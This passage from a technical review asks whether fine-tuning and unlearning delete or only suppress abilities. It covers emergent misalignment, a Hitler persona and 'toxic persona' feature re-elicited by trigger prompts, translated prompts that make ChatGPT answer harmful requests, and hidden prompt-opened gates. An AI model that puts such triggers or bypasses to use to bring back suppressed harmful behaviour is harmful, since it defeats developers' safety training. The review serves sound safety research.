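Levels 2 and 3 thus move from suppression to erasure, as the definitions predict. Level 1 is an exception because a random network learns it within very few steps, whereas a fine-tuned network first has to undo the suppression. Relearning level 1 was therefore slow even while its representations were intact, and it would have counted as erased from the start if judged by relearning time alone.

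Relearning also became slower before the linear probe showed any loss. Fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, so there was more suppression to undo. Slower relearning can therefore come from deeper suppression as well as from lost information. These results come from a single training run, and the comparison with a random network doesn't separate memory of the deleted rules from knowledge of the rules that remained.

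### Forgetting French

Luo and colleagues ran an experiment with real text and a better control. They trained a transformer with 34 million weights on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then fine-tuned it only on English. Well before 100 steps of fine-tuning, the model had almost stopped producing French.

Researchers tested whether a language model could still process French during fine-tuning by comparing its activations on normal French sentences with those on the same sentences with the words scrambled. Activations that hardly differ suggest that the model no longer processes the meaning of a sentence. The two sets became much more alike only after about 100 steps of fine-tuning. After that point, coherent French text also stopped helping the model predict a following English sentence.

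They then resumed bilingual training from several points. A model fine-tuned on English alone for 100 steps recovered French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, recovery was almost as slow as learning French was for a model trained only on English. Measured by relearning speed, fine-tuning had removed nearly all the benefit of the earlier French training in about 1 per cent as many steps as pretraining took.

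The result was similar when they removed English instead, and when they replaced French with Turkish, which has a very different grammar from English. It was also similar without weight decay. When decay was used, it was expected to take about $1/(\eta\lambda) \approx 170{,}000$ steps, too slow to explain the loss of French within 1,000.

However, the researchers tested the effect of the learning rate only on the artificial grammar. In the bilingual model, learning more English might reuse weights that had served French, which would be a different cause from random drift. The gap between the two stages was also much smaller there than in the grammar. Larger models provide only weak support. When the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen coding models (0.5 and 1.5 billion weights) to use a single style of indentation or text formatting, they found a similar separation only in some cases.

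### Are wrappers an early stage of forgetting?

The two timescales can explain much of the apparent conflict between findings that fine-tuning leaves capabilities intact and findings that it destroys them. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned for 10,000 steps at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. If the speed at which representations are lost is proportional to the square of the learning rate, they last 100 times as many steps at a tenth of the rate and 10,000 times as many at a hundredth. Fine-tuning may therefore have ended well before the slow stage. The probes found the clearest damage at the higher of the two rates, which fits this explanation.

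Random drift alone doesn't explain why, in those experiments, the damage at the higher rate depended on how often the network had counted *b* in pretraining, or why the damage in the Tracr network depended on whether the data allowed a shortcut. Fine-tuning seems able to rewrite a capability directly when a new task can use its parts, whereas the grammar experiment only removed rules. When Luo and colleagues instead replaced the rules at one level with new ones, the network soon lost the ability to predict from that level and those above it, and then had to relearn them. They don't claim that this erased the old representations.

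The timescales also don't show where a wrapper is. It can be a few neurons that hide a counting ability or thousands of tiny changes that hide toxicity, and the same slow loss could follow in either case.

Nobody has yet shown that preference training has a slow stage. Lee and colleagues ended training after about 6,000 pairs of answers, when the loss on held-out pairs stopped improving. DPO's pull towards the original model acts on the model's outputs, not directly on its weights, so it may not protect unused representations the way a pull on the weights does. One could test this by continuing DPO long after the toxicity score levelled off and periodically checking whether multiplying the same seven key vectors by 10 still made the model toxic.

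## Behaviour switched on and off by the prompt

Sometimes a different prompt restores an ability that fine-tuning has suppressed. The weights stay the same, so the input switches the ability on or off.

### Guessing the task

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2023) suggests that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt poses. Fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. The older skill may still be there, but the model seldom uses it.

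They first tested this on transformers that solve artificial regression problems. Each prompt lists pairs of inputs $x$ and outputs $y=w\cdot x$, with some noise, and the network has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. The hidden numbers $w$ define the task. In pretraining, $w$ came either from a fixed list or from a continuous range. For the first kind of problem, the best method is to work out which entries on the list fit the pairs. For the second, it is a general regression that works for any $w$. A network that doesn't know which kind it faces should average the two answers:

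$$\hat y=g\,\hat y_{\text{list}}+(1-g)\,\hat y_{\text{general}},\qquad \frac{g}{1-g}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{list}}}{p_{\text{general}}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of list problems in training, and $p_{\text{list}}$ and $p_{\text{general}}$ are the probabilities of the observed pairs under each kind of problem.

Suppose the pairs are four times as probable under the general kind. With $\alpha=0.5$, the list answer gets a weight of 0.2. If fine-tuning on list problems acts like raising $\alpha$ to 0.99, that weight rises to 0.96. The network can still do general regression, but the result hardly affects its answer.

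Fine-tuning on the list made the networks worse at general problems, especially those that resembled list problems. Kotha and colleagues recovered part of the lost performance by multiplying every $y$ in the prompt by a constant, which made the problem look less like one from the list, and dividing the network's answer by the same constant. If the scaling makes the pairs 1,000 times as probable under the general kind as under the list kind, the weight on the list answer falls from 0.96 to 0.09.

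For language models, they translated the prompts into other languages, because most fine-tuning data is in English. Instruction training had weakened the models' ability to follow a pattern of examples, and fine-tuning on code had reduced their reasoning ability. Translated prompts recovered some of both. Translation also made ChatGPT more willing to answer harmful requests. By the definitions used here, fine-tuning had at least partly suppressed these abilities. Luo and colleagues think such models have gone through the fast stage of forgetting but not the slow one.

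*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) had already described in-context learning as inferring a hidden concept from the prompt. But examples in a prompt may do more than select a stored skill. In the linear model of *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), examples change the weights on groups of tasks and also shift the groups themselves. Translation is therefore better evidence that a skill survived than a prompt full of new examples would be.

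In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the shift inside four language models that they fine-tuned on one task after another. They summarised each task as a *function vector*, the sum of the average outputs of the ten attention heads that mattered most to it. They conclude that forgetting comes mainly from activating the wrong function, not from overwriting the old one. In one Llama 2 model, the score for counting objects fell to 67 per cent of its original value, then rose to 122 per cent after two more tasks, which would be surprising if the model had lost the skill.

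One of their results is harder to explain this way. After a series of classification tasks, the same model's average score on four general tests fell by 4.5 points without examples in the prompt, but by 19.6 points with five examples. If the model only needed help recognising the task, examples should have made the drop smaller. Fine-tuning may have damaged its ability to infer a task from examples, which would mean it damaged the mechanism that selects a behaviour from the prompt.

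### Asking for the unwanted trait

Developers can also deliberately use the prompt to control a behaviour. They use *inoculation prompting* when training data teaches an unwanted trait along with a useful skill. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published the technique at about the same time, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

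Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish on new questions without that instruction, but still often wrote in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the model then used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When only the Spanish examples had the instruction, it reliably answered in French.

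They also tested *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect for three datasets, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

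The controls suggest that the instruction's meaning matters. A placebo with similar wording that did not mention the flaws in the code gave no protection, and neither did a meaningless string. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly, though the effect was weaker in a similar test with "Alice" and capital letters.

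Wichers and colleagues applied the method to four other unwanted behaviours: writing code that passes only the visible test, relying on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and insulting people. Suitable instructions reduced all four and mostly preserved the intended skills. Unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", worked much less well. Small changes in wording could also matter a lot, as when "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

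Both teams suggest that the instruction leaves the model with less to learn. Suppose a model uses Spanish with probability 0.01 by default and 0.95 when told to. Training raises the score for Spanish in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability. The first update is therefore proportional to 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, about 20 times smaller. In support, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out more of the behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

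However, in one of the models, none of the instructions produced any cheating on code before training, but they still reduced cheating afterwards. The model may instead have learned to cheat mainly when it received the instruction, in which case inoculation wouldn't have prevented it from learning to cheat.

### The trait comes back

If the instruction switches the behaviour on and off, restoring it should bring the behaviour back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment*. Their training data mixed about 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions in an unusual format, whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked for their name in that format, models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31 per cent of the time.

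Inoculating with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced how often the models claimed to be Hitler to 1 per cent or less in seven of ten training runs. But when the researchers restored the instruction, the protected models made the claim nearly every time. The instruction does not mention Hitler, so the models must have learned the persona and tied it to the instruction.

Other prompts also triggered the Hitler persona. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced it in up to 90 per cent of answers from some models and in none from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often produced it. When the inoculation instruction instead asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might give, only prompts very similar to that instruction triggered the persona.

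The same happened with insecure code. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers when told to be "maximally truth-seeking", but the original model and one trained on secure code did not. Tan and colleagues had already found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict which prompts would do this. They inoculated Qwen models against five kinds of bad advice. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time by default and 48.1 per cent of the time under the original "malicious, evil" instruction. Some of that increase could be simple obedience, since the instruction is to be malicious.

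For each test prompt, they compared the model's activations just before it answered with its average activations on the inoculated training examples. The table shows how well this comparison predicted the strength of each prompt's effect. It also shows how well similarity in the prompts' meaning, measured by a separate text model, predicted it. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ranked the prompts perfectly by the strength of their effect.

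| Trait and model size | Similar activations | Similar text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A prompt can therefore look harmless to a person but put the model in nearly the same state as the inoculation instruction does. These are correlations, so they don't show that the similar state causes the behaviour.

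Some changes to training make the gate narrower. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) kept the inoculation instruction on only some training examples and gave the others a neutral prompt. On average across six tests, this reduced the unwanted trait under other prompts, and varying the neutral prompt reduced it further. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaced the English description of the trait with a newly trained token, which users can't type. After training with the English description, typing it made 12 to 32 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 8 per cent under the new method. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also used a learned token, but three prompts without it still increased misalignment.

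The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation instruction, 21.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. This may help explain why Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. Anthropic measured this without the inoculation instruction, so the figure doesn't show how much misalignment would return if the instruction were used.

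### A persona inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied how narrow training changes a model internally. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o and compared the activity of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and tested each by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations.

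The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. It activated on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards by giving it a persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Several other influential features concerned sarcasm.

This could explain emergent misalignment. A model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and making a malicious one more active is an easy way to fit examples of bad advice. The character then affects answers on other topics too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, and steering a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of answers misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits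 a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted its persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it less likely that such training creates them.

A small amount of further training restored good behaviour. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, the same amount of training left 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned.

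### Removed or dormant?

This rapid recovery suggests that retraining mostly changes which persona the model uses. It would be hard for 140 examples to erase everything GPT-4o had learned about malicious characters, and nothing in them required the model to forget it. The original, well-behaved GPT-4o also had the persona feature, so restoring good behaviour returns the persona to about its earlier state, available but normally inactive.

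The harmful training created or strengthened the link between insecure code and the persona. The model retrained on secure code wrote insecure code less often than the one retrained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining on data from an unrelated field mainly suppresses the broader misalignment, while retraining on data from the original field does more to reverse the training that caused it.

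Dubiński and colleagues found that very little of the link survived much longer retraining. They trained misaligned GPT-4o models on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, and the models then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a prompt told the models to format their answers as Python strings, 0.41 per cent of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

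Relearning would be a more sensitive test. Researchers could train the restored model and the original GPT-4o on insecure code and compare how many examples each needs to become misaligned. If the restored model needed far fewer, the link was only dormant.

### A learned gate is not a switch

A developer who builds a switch into a model, as Roland and colleagues do, decides who may use the module it controls. A learned gate responds to the text of the prompt, so anyone who can write part of the prompt may be able to open it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes closing the gate by training the model to respond to prompts containing the inoculation instruction as it would if the instruction were absent, but this requires knowing the instruction.

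Often nobody knows exactly which prompts will switch a learned behaviour on. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A developer who didn't know about the poisoned recipes would have had little reason to test the fishing-trip prompt.

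Unlike a designed switch, a learned gate can also be partly open, and it can vary from one training run to the next. It may not control a separate module either. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Lasnier and colleagues on models trained to change language when the input contains a trigger. The attention heads that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally represent the output language, so removing them to disable the trigger could also damage the model's ordinary use of that language.

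## Telling a silenced feature from a deleted one

If no known prompt brings a behaviour back, the model may have lost it, or nobody may have tried the right prompt. To find out which, researchers have to look inside the network or change it. These tests are easiest to check on a network small enough that researchers know exactly what it stores and where.

### Two features on one line

Samanta and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The input $x$ is a list of 16 numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is present a tenth of the time, with a strength between 0.2 and 1, and is otherwise 0. The encoder compresses $x$ into four numbers, $h=Ex$, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ as $\text{ReLU}(Uh+b)$. The 16 features have to share four dimensions, which is called superposition.

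In the main experiments, two of the features, A and B, pointed in exactly opposite directions. If A at full strength moves the compressed state by (0.2, 0, 0, 0), B moves it by (−0.2, 0, 0, 0). The researchers imposed this arrangement, but training can also produce it. When the encoder learned its own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5 per cent of runs if they occurred independently, and in 48 per cent if they never occurred together.

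Setting the state's component along B's direction to zero, an obvious way to delete B, also deletes A, because A's whole effect lies along the same line. In 30 such networks, this edit reduced detection of B to chance and more than doubled the error on A.

If the two directions aren't exactly in line, a linear map can separate them, but at a cost. Let $u$ and $v$ be the directions of A and B, each of length 1, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a map $P$ keeps A, so $Pu=u$, and deletes B, so $Pv=0$. We can split A's direction into a part along B and a part at right angles to it:

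$$u=\rho v+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,s$$

where $s$ also has length 1. Applying $P$ to both sides removes the $v$ term and leaves $u=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Ps$. The map therefore stretches $s$ from length 1 to length

$$(1-\rho^2)^{-1/2}$$

Every linear map that keeps A and deletes B must amplify some input by at least this factor. It is 1.15 for $\rho=0.5$ and 3.20 for $\rho=0.95$, where the directions are close and any noise along $s$ more than triples. No such map exists when $\rho$ is 1 or −1, because it would have to keep and delete the same line.

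The bound applies only to linear edits of the compressed state. A network can avoid it by leaving the state unchanged and silencing B at the output, where the ReLU makes the decoder nonlinear.

### Restoring one bias

To silence B, Samanta and colleagues froze the encoder and continued training with a penalty on B's output. In theory, the decoder would have minimized the loss by shrinking that output to a seventeenth of its size, and the output would have distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it just as well as before. In practice, training usually pushed the sum before the ReLU below zero, so the output was 0 for nearly every input. The error on A did not change.

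*AUROC* measures detection as the probability that a randomly chosen input with B gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Across 100 networks with opposite directions, the silenced output had an AUROC of 0.505. Resetting one number, B's bias, to its value before suppression raised the AUROC to 0.815. In a separate group of 30 networks, the AUROC was 0.853 before suppression and 0.820 after the bias was reset, so the change in bias accounted for most of the loss.

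The recovery was partial. With a threshold set to give false alarms on about 1 per cent of inputs without B, the repaired output detected B in about 36 per cent of the inputs that contained it. Some information was already missing before suppression. Because A and B push the state in opposite directions, the state depends only on the difference between their strengths. A alone at 0.3 produces the same state as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3, so no decoder can tell them apart.

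B's survival in the state was expected, since the researchers had frozen the encoder. The more useful result came from a failed repair, which replaced B's ReLU with an absolute value so that negative sums would produce positive outputs instead of zero. On inputs with B, the average squared error fell from 0.397 to 0.229, close to the 0.223 from restoring the bias. But on inputs without B, the output was often large.

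For example, suppose B adds 0.5 to the sum, A subtracts 0.5, and the suppressed bias is −1. The sum is −0.5 for B alone, −1 for an empty input and −1.5 for A alone. Taking the absolute value gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the output is highest when only A is present. Resetting the bias to 0 and keeping the ReLU instead gives 0.5 for B alone and 0 for the other two. In all 100 networks, the absolute value ranked inputs with only A above inputs with only B. On ordinary mixed inputs, it scored 0.159, much worse than guessing.

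A test of recovery needs to include inputs that lack the feature. Otherwise, any change that makes the output larger can look like a restored ability.

A small output is also weak evidence of lost detection. With a smooth nonlinearity instead of the ReLU, suppression made B's output about 20 times smaller, but its AUROC stayed at 0.85. The silencing doesn't depend on A and B lying along the same line, either. When they were at right angles, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.811, almost the same as when they pointed in opposite directions.

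### Why training the other outputs weakens B

Restoring the bias stopped working when the encoder could change during suppression. When the encoder trained as fast as the decoder, the length of B's contribution to the state fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501. With the encoder frozen but one trainable layer added before the output, restoring the bias still gave an AUROC of 0.538.

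Training the other outputs was enough to weaken B, even without the penalty on B's own output, provided B still occurred in the data. Samanta and colleagues took 30 networks in which they had already silenced B, unfroze the encoder and trained copies of each network in three ways. When they trained only the other 15 outputs, B's contribution fell to 0.0025. When they did the same but set B to 0 in every input, B's contribution stayed at exactly 0.2. Training only B's own output left it at 0.176.

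They explain this by interference. B shares four dimensions with 15 other features, so its presence disturbs their outputs. In this experiment B occurs independently of the others, so the disturbance is pure noise to them. Suppose another output would be correct except for a disturbance $cv\xi$, where $v$ is the size of B's contribution, $c$ is how strongly the output responds to it, and $\xi$ is B's strength minus its average. If $\xi$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error is

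$$c^2v^2\sigma^2$$

This is smallest at $v=0$. Its slope is $2c^2\sigma^2v$, so gradient descent shrinks B's contribution by a fixed fraction at each step. When the network also has to report B, the loss on B's own output counteracts this shrinkage. In a control where the encoder was trained without suppression, B's contribution averaged 0.34 but varied widely between networks.

The calculation assumes that $c$ stays fixed and that B is unrelated to the other features. If B helped to predict one of them, training could preserve part of B. Knowledge in a language model is usually related to other knowledge, so it isn't clear how strongly this pressure acts there. The pressure probably doesn't explain the slow loss that Luo and colleagues saw in their artificial grammar, because the deleted rules never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

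### What a failed probe leaves open

After the encoder had trained, a linear probe of the compressed state could also barely detect B. A more flexible probe, built from many small decision trees, could still detect it, so B had not been fully deleted. The table gives the AUROC of each test after suppression.

| Test for B | Encoder frozen | Encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Restored bias | 0.820 | 0.501 |
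| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Decision-tree probe | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Decision-tree probe with noise added | 0.915 | 0.502 |

Much of the difference between the probes may come from the roughly 21 per cent of inputs ($0.9^{15}$) in which none of the other 15 features is present. For these inputs, the state is exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it. A decision tree can separate the two states by placing thresholds right beside zero, but a linear probe gives them nearly the same score. Noise a tenth of the typical size of the state is enough to hide the difference.

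A failed probe therefore shows only that this type of probe, trained on this much data, found nothing. Even after the failure with added noise, a better probe might succeed. But the remaining information was so faint that the network's own decoder could hardly have used it.

These are small networks with artificial inputs, and restoring the bias required a saved copy of its earlier value. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that unlearning in language models works the same way.

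### Restoring features in image classifiers

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried a similar repair on larger networks. They took a transformer pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned it to sort images into ten classes. They then applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget one class, such as birds.

They used sparse autoencoders to find 20 or 40 features, depending on the dataset, that best identified the forgotten class. Removing these features from the original network lowered accuracy on that class by 83 to 99 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than 1. For each test image, they then changed each feature's value in the unlearned network to

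$$\hat h=h_{\text{unl}}+10\,(h_{\text{orig}}-h_{\text{unl}})$$

where $h_{\text{unl}}$ is its value in the unlearned network and $h_{\text{orig}}$ is its value when the original network sees the same image.

Most methods appeared only to suppress the class. For example, training on random labels reduced accuracy on birds to 0 per cent, but restoring the features in any of three layers raised it to 100 per cent. Jang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers of such networks keep the information even though it does not show in the output.

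The formula weakens this conclusion. Suppose a feature has the value 2 in the original network. If its value in the unlearned network is 0.5, the test sets it to 15.5. If the unlearned network has lost the feature completely, the value is 0 and the test sets it to 20. In both cases the original network detects the bird, and the test passes that result to the unlearned network. A high score shows that the later layers still turn the feature into the label "bird", but not that the unlearned network can recognise birds by itself.

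In a control experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained network only on the nine classes other than birds. Restoration still raised its accuracy on birds from 0 to as much as 99.6 per cent. They attribute this to features left over from pretraining, which is plausible. A high score after restoration therefore doesn't show that unlearning failed to remove what fine-tuning had taught.

A score of zero is ambiguous too. Restoration never recovered any accuracy after one method that resets whole layers, which Jang and colleagues interpret as effective deletion. But the earlier layers might still detect birds, and the reset layers may have learned to read different directions. The induction experiments showed this kind of mismatch when layers were moved between separately trained networks.

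A better test would amplify the unlearned network's own feature values instead of importing them, so a feature the network no longer computed would stay at zero.

### Relearning and collateral damage

Xu and colleagues classify forgetting in language models by whether brief retraining reverses it and by how much unlearning damages other knowledge. They call forgetting *catastrophic* if performance on retained data also collapses. The table shows three outcomes for Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, after it unlearned scientific abstracts and computer code. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on retained data.

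| Outcome | Forget set: unlearned, then retrained | Retained data: unlearned, then retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, catastrophic | 9.1, then 80.0 | 6.2, then 65.0 |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | 0.0, then 2.1 | 0.0, then 1.8 |
| Seemingly irreversible, limited damage | 37.8, then 46.9 | 55.9, then 58.3 |

Both catastrophic runs processed 100 removal requests with gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. They differed only in learning rate, which was six times as high in the irreversible run. In the reversible run, retraining on the forget set alone also restored accuracy on the retained data. The model is unlikely to have relearned so much from a set that excluded that data, so most of the ability probably survived the apparent collapse.

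In the irreversible run, the model recovered neither the forget set nor the retained data, so its failure to relearn is a sign of general damage, not evidence that unlearning removed only the targeted knowledge.

The run with limited damage looks closest to what unlearning is meant to achieve, but its test was easier. It used a method that updates only the most influential weights, and the researchers retrained the model on half the usual amount of retained data and nothing from the forget set. Accuracy on the forget set still rose by 9 points. Xu and colleagues call the result only seemingly irreversible.

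The remaining category is reversible forgetting with little damage elsewhere. One of the paper's examples is a run of negative preference optimisation after six removal requests. The example is weak because the forgetting was mild and retraining still did not reverse it. Accuracy on the forget set was 71.6 per cent before retraining and 71.2 per cent after.

Tests that don't retrain the model can miss abilities that retraining would restore. After another run of gradient ascent had reduced accuracy on the forget set to 0, Xu and colleagues tried rewording the inputs, giving the model five examples, adding a prompt designed to bypass safeguards, and storing the weights less precisely. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03 per cent, but retraining raised it to 78.2 per cent.

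The next table shows how much the choice of retraining data affected accuracy on the forget set after retraining. It lists the amounts of data relative to the size of the forget set.

| Retraining data | 10 per cent as much | 60 per cent as much | Equal amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 67.3 | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| Retained data | 0.05 | 45.2 | 75.9 |
| Unrelated data | 0.02 | 38.8 | 65.7 |

Recovery after training on the forget set is weak evidence of suppression by itself, because that data contains the answers. The rise to 65.7 per cent after training on unrelated data, which doesn't contain them, suggests that unlearning had suppressed something. But it may have suppressed only a general ability to predict English and code. Only a comparison with a model that had never seen the forgotten abstracts could show how much memory of them returned.

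Xu and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require retraining. They measured how far a model's average activations moved along the two directions in which those activations originally varied most. In Yi-6B, the average distance was about 12 after the reversible run in the table and 133 after the irreversible one, although accuracy was similarly poor after both.

These distances can't be compared across models. After retraining, a Qwen model that had moved 40 units recovered almost fully, while a Llama model that had moved only 1.3 units reached 44 per cent accuracy on the forget set. A developer would have to calibrate the measure separately for each model.

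### Similar sentences bring back names

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* provides a cleaner relearning test, using facts that no model could have learned in pretraining. The data consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on all of them, made it unlearn ten authors, and tested whether it could still give those authors' full names.

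They compared two sets of retraining data. One contained other questions about the ten authors, such as where they were born, and the other contained questions about the full names of different authors. A control model that had never trained on the ten authors produced none of the target names after retraining on either set. Any target names the unlearned model recovered must therefore have come from something that unlearning had left behind.

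To measure how similar two sentences are, the researchers counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{number of changes}}{\text{length of the longer sentence}}$$

For example, turning "cart" into "cat" takes one deletion, so their similarity is 0.75. The name questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

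With all three unlearning methods tested, the name questions about other authors brought back more of the forgotten names than the other set did. This is surprising because the other set contained the forgotten names.

This seems to have happened because unlearning suppressed the wrong words. Most answers contained a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. As unlearning continued, the loss rose more on the stock phrase than on the name. Suppose the model produces the phrase with a probability of 0.001, but follows it with the right name half the time. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.0005. If training on other authors raises the phrase's probability to 0.9, the answer's probability rises to 0.45, even though the model has learned nothing new about the forgotten author.

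The researchers tested this explanation by rewording the target questions in many ways before unlearning, so that their average similarity to the retraining questions fell to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, training on other authors' names no longer brought the forgotten ones back. Unlearning also took fewer steps and did less harm, with the model scoring an average of 0.31 on retained authors, compared with 0.16 when it had unlearned the original questions.

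Counting character changes is a crude way to measure sentence structure, however. In a test with facts about Harry Potter, the similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.18 for placeholder Latin text and 0.19 for passages about Harry. Training on either led to about the same recovery. This is hard to attribute to shared syntax, and almost any further training may weaken some kinds of suppression.

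Sentence form might also partly explain the pattern Xu and colleagues found. Their retained data came from the same field as the forget set, so it probably resembled the forget set in style as well as subject matter. Its advantage over unrelated data doesn't show which similarity mattered.

### Choosing between the tests

A positive result in any of these tests is usually more informative than a negative one.

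| Test | What success can show | What failure can mean besides deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The network can perform the function on those inputs | Suppression, or the wrong prompt |
| Probe | The activations carry the information | The probe is too simple or had too little data |
| Restoration | The rest of the network can still use the feature | The repair was wrong, or later layers have changed |
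| Relearning | Something left in the weights speeds up recovery | The wrong data, deep suppression or general damage |

A successful test can still mislead without a suitable control. The control for an output or restoration test is a set of inputs that lack the feature, and for a probe or relearning test it is a network that never learned the function.

The tests also measure different things, so the right one depends on why someone wants the information removed. For a hazardous capability, the main concern is how much effort it would take to restore it, and relearning tests measure this most directly. A faint trace that only a specialised probe can read may not matter much in that case, but it could matter a great deal for private data, because someone could read a person's details from the activations without getting the model to output them.

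## Training modules that can be switched off

It is hard to tell whether an ordinary network has lost a function, partly because nobody chose where the network would store it. A developer can instead decide before training which weights will learn the function, and later switch off or delete those weights.

### A mask for every task

In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) used masks to fit several image-classification tasks into one network without letting a new task overwrite an old one. They started with a network of about 134 million weights, already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In one version, they set the smallest half of its weights to zero, retrained the rest to recover the lost accuracy, and then froze the retrained weights. They then trained the freed weights on a second task, such as recognising makes of car. Pruning again after each task left room for the next.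 Applying a task's mask returns the network exactly to its state when it finished learning that task.

Error on the original task rose from 28.4 to 29.3 per cent after the first pruning, and later learning could not change it. After three more tasks, the network took up 595 megabytes, compared with 2,173 for four separate networks. But each new task left fewer free weights for the next. Error on cars was 16.0 per cent when they were the first task added and 19.9 per cent when they were the third.

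This design builds in reuse, because a new task can use all the weights frozen before it. The new tasks also needed few weights of their own. When new weights made up only about 5 per cent of the network, error on cars was 17.8 per cent, compared with 15.8 per cent when the task kept all the weights available to it. Because later tasks depend on earlier ones, deleting the oldest task's weights would damage every task that came later, though deleting the newest task's weights would leave the older tasks intact. The network also has to run one task at a time, because each mask changes what the later layers receive.

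*Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) left a trained network unchanged and learned only a mask for each new task, so the order of the tasks no longer mattered. The masks could only select from the network's existing weights. *Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman and colleagues, 2020) learned masks over random, untrained weights. Everything learned about a task is in its mask, so deleting the mask erases the task, but the network has no trained part that several tasks can reuse.

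*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) applied designed gates to language models. It replaced each MLP layer with a set of *experts*, one for each domain of text, and sent each text only through its domain's expert. Disabling an expert gives roughly the model that training without that domain would have produced. However, experts can't share what they learn, so each has to learn the basics of language separately, and an expert for a rare domain has little text to learn them from. The method also requires every training text to be labeled with its domain.

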